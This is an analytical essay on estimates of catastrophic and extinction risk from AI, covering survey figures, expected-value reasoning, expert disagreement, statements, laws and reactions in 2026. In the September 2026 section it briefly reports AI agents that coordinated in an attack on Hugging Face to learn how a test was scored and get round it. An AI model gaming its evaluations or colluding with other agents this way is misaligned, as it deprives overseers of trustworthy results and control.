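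In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which most researchers wanted to slow or stop the most advanced work, and takes it as a sign that worry has spread beyond campaigners. But unease about where AI was heading was never confined to campaigners. Donald Michie found it among computer scientists in 1972.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

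Harari and colleagues argued that because nobody would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, nobody should rush the development of AI. The usual way to examine such an argument is to multiply the size of the loss by its probability.

Suppose that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that some precaution, such as a slower pace of development, would cut its probability by a tenth. If $p$ is the probability without the precaution, then

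$$\text{expected lives saved} = p \times 0.1 \times 8\text{ billion}$$

The table applies this to three survey probabilities. The lowest is roughly the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100, the middle is the 2023 AI Impacts median, and the highest is the median at the 2026 summit on threats to human survival.

| Probability of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the precaution |
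|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 32 million | 3.2 million |
| 5% | 400 million | 40 million |
| 25% | 2 billion | 200 million |

Precautions can also do harm. If slower development delayed new medicines and caused 10 million deaths, the precaution would be worth taking at probabilities of 5 and 25 per cent but not at 0.4 per cent. The break-even point is 1.25 per cent. If the delay caused only one million deaths, the precaution would be worth taking at all three probabilities. The argument therefore does not depend on the well-known 10 per cent figure, and someone who agrees with the superforecasters can still favour precautions that do little harm.

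The example treats each figure as the chance that everyone dies, but only the 0.4 per cent comes from a question about extinction alone, and the 25 per cent includes disasters that have nothing to do with AI. It also takes the stated probabilities at face value. When Ezra Karger and colleagues changed the format of a question about extinction, the public's median answer was 1 in 15 million instead of 5 per cent. By the formula, the precaution would then save about 53 lives instead of 40 million.

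Researchers estimated how likely a disaster was, but no survey supplied the most important number, which is how much a particular policy would reduce that likelihood. A policy could even increase the risk, for example if careful companies slowed down and careless ones did not. If a disaster would kill all 8 billion people, a policy that raised its probability by a tenth would add 3.2 million expected deaths at an initial probability of 0.4 per cent and 200 million at 25 per cent. People with the highest estimates therefore have the most reason to check that a measure works before they support it.

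The calculation also ignores future generations. Counting them can make the loss so large that even a 1 in 15 million chance of it justifies almost any sacrifice to prevent it. Many people take this as a sign that multiplying the probability by the loss is a poor guide when the probability is tiny and not known accurately. That objection is much weaker when the probability is 5 per cent.

### Guesses presented as measurements

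The comparison with a plane wrongly suggests that researchers have worked out the risk as engineers would. AI Impacts warned in the introduction to its 2022 questionnaire that many questions involved "substantial uncertainties", and told respondents, "Please just give us your current best guesses." No respondent had a record of past cases to count or a model that others could check. In her account of the method for AI Impacts, Grace calls the answers rough estimates and says that analysing the dangers more thoroughly would often be a better response than acting on the exact numbers.

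Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written about human extinction, told the reporters who interviewed Grace that surveys of AI experts "don't have a good track record". Torres cited a 2012 study in which experts' long-run predictions about AI were no more accurate than the public's. This is a reason to trust the survey percentages less, but not to treat the risk as zero.

News reports can make a guess sound like a finding through their choice of verb. NDTV wrote that more than 270 experts had "assessed" a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years without more safeguards. The study, by Saeri and colleagues, gives separate figures for overlapping risks but no single overall figure.

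Once a guess is widely known, it can also seem to confirm itself. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and their typical answer was 10 per cent. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect the models' training data, which include published polls of experts, and choices that developers made in training them. If so, the models are repeating a published figure, and their answers are not independent support for the researchers' estimate. People who have read the figure in newspapers may also repeat it when they answer a survey, and this would be hard to detect.

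### What follows from disagreement

Since experts disagree so widely, one might conclude that governments should wait until they agree. This doesn't follow. Suppose a minister thinks it 90 per cent likely that the right probability is 0.4 per cent and 10 per cent likely that it is 25. The probability she should use is

$$0.9 \times 0.4\% + 0.1 \times 25\% = 2.86\%$$

That is above the break-even point in the earlier example, even though she is nearly certain that the sceptics are right. Disagreement would justify doing nothing only if the possible errors on each side were about equally harmful, or if waiting would settle the matter in time. Waiting seems unlikely to do so, because in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the answer to even one of the best questions about events before 2030 would hardly have narrowed the gap between the two sides.

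Optimists often say that earlier predictions of doom failed, and the Los Angeles Times mentions the Y2K bug, a fault that threatened to make computers misread dates in the year 2000. Programmers spent years fixing that bug beforehand, so the example supports confidence that people can solve a problem they take seriously. That is a reason to work on catastrophic risks without delay.

Disagreement matters in deciding what to do, because licensing only a few companies might reassure people who fear runaway machines but alarm people who fear concentrated power. Averaging the two groups' probabilities would not help a government decide which fear to act on.

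### Statements and laws

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group in San Francisco, published the best-known collective document on the subject. The 22-word statement, which Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* prints in full, contains no percentage. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic.

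The statement is about priorities, so a person who puts the risk at 0.4 per cent could sign it as readily as one who puts it at 40 per cent. It doesn't mention loss of control or any other cause, which made it easy for people with different fears to agree but made their agreement less informative. The professor of AI who wrote the Freethink article supported reducing any risk of extinction, but thought such wording was bound to create alarm and wanted an explanation of how extinction might happen.

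Andrew Ng sat on the AAAI panel that played down loss of control in 2009. He was still unconvinced in 2023, when he wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he respected several of the signatories but struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology. They noted that 10 Downing Street had already invoked extinction risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Officials were evidently using the idea before there was agreement on what it covered.

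The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 30 countries support, is far more specific about control. It describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The 2026 edition was published in February, several months before the incidents that made the subject front-page news. It says that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and that current systems show early signs of some of the relevant abilities but not enough to cause it. This is more useful to a government than a median survey answer, because the report names abilities that evaluators can look for.

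Lawmakers have since proposed measures that need very different amounts of evidence to justify them. According to the Los Angeles Times, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI until a federal regulator sets safety rules. Citing the AI Impacts median in support of the bill would stretch the survey's findings, because the survey asked about "future AI advances" and not about superintelligence. Two Californian laws signed in September are easier to defend, because even someone who dismisses the risk of extinction might support them. One sets up a framework for independent organisations to check whether AI systems comply with state law, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

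### September 2026

The subject came up again because of what AI agents did that summer, above all in July's attack on Hugging Face. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, as summarised by SMARTmania, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those that joined the attack did so mainly to find out how OpenAI's test was scored and get round it. Other developers soon disclosed similar incidents.

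In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

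Hubinger's figure looks like the one from the surveys, but it is far more pessimistic. The AI Impacts question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, and the version with a time limit allowed a hundred years. If the chance of extinction were 10 per cent in every decade, the chance over a century would be

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

Hubinger may well think the danger is concentrated in the next few years, in which case the total would be lower. Even so, an audience that heard "10 per cent" from both him and a survey could easily have thought the two figures meant the same thing.

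Reporters changed this figure as well. The Los Angeles Times article's summary says that Anthropic researchers saw more than a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity "this decade", while the article itself correctly reports that Hubinger said within the *next* decade. The summary seems to have combined his number with Coxon's warning, which gave the end of the decade as a deadline but included no number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) understated the figure, reporting that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which could mean one in a billion.

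NDTV reported that Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, puts the chance that AI could kill everyone at 10 per cent, potentially within a decade. But in the BBC interview it quotes, he said, "It doesn't seem unreasonable to me." This is a weaker claim, because a person can find somebody else's estimate reasonable without having made their own, and might find 3 or 30 per cent reasonable too.

Other insiders' figures appeared beside his, and they don't all refer to the same event.

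| Person | Figure | What it refers to | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within the next decade | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10 to 20% (an earlier estimate) | Extinction caused by AI | Axios |
| Elon Musk | Up to 20% | "The risk", not further defined | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | SMARTmania |
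| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | SMARTmania |

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, gave no number but made the clearest statement about control. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better ways of aligning it, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. Most of the survey questions don't separate the condition, the loss of control and the deaths in this way. He also saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

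Personal estimates have some advantages over a survey, because the person is named, can explain the figure and may know systems that outsiders have never used. AI Impacts acknowledges that its own sample probably has too few people from the leading companies. But these individuals were not systematically sampled. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that broadly agrees with Coxon, interviewed Nanda and Irving as part of a series. Palisade says its sample is not representative, because it approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

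Some observers took Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. The suspicion is reasonable, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited a similar suspicion of herself in her Palisade interview, because the company pays her. But a firm about to sell shares has a strong reason not to tell investors that it lacks a plan for controlling its main product. The financial motive could run either way, so it is weak evidence about whether the estimate is right.

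Axios suggested that inside an AI company, 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent, while outsiders hear it as they would a warning from an aircraft maker. If so, many readers took the figure more literally than it was meant. That does not make their alarm a mistake, because an aircraft would not be allowed to carry passengers if its maker were very unsure whether it would crash.

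The surveys people cited that month could not show whether the incidents had changed researchers' minds. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts had collected its latest answers in December 2024. The MIT study had finished in November 2025 and the summit poll in February 2026, all before the incidents. The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers came after them, in October, but had no earlier round for comparison.

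A Bloomberg article that month discussed whether AI would kill everyone. According to Insider.gr's Greek-language account, the article's best answer was that nobody knows, and its second-best was probably not, though the odds remain worryingly high. The article took its odds from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose members had finished answering on 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.
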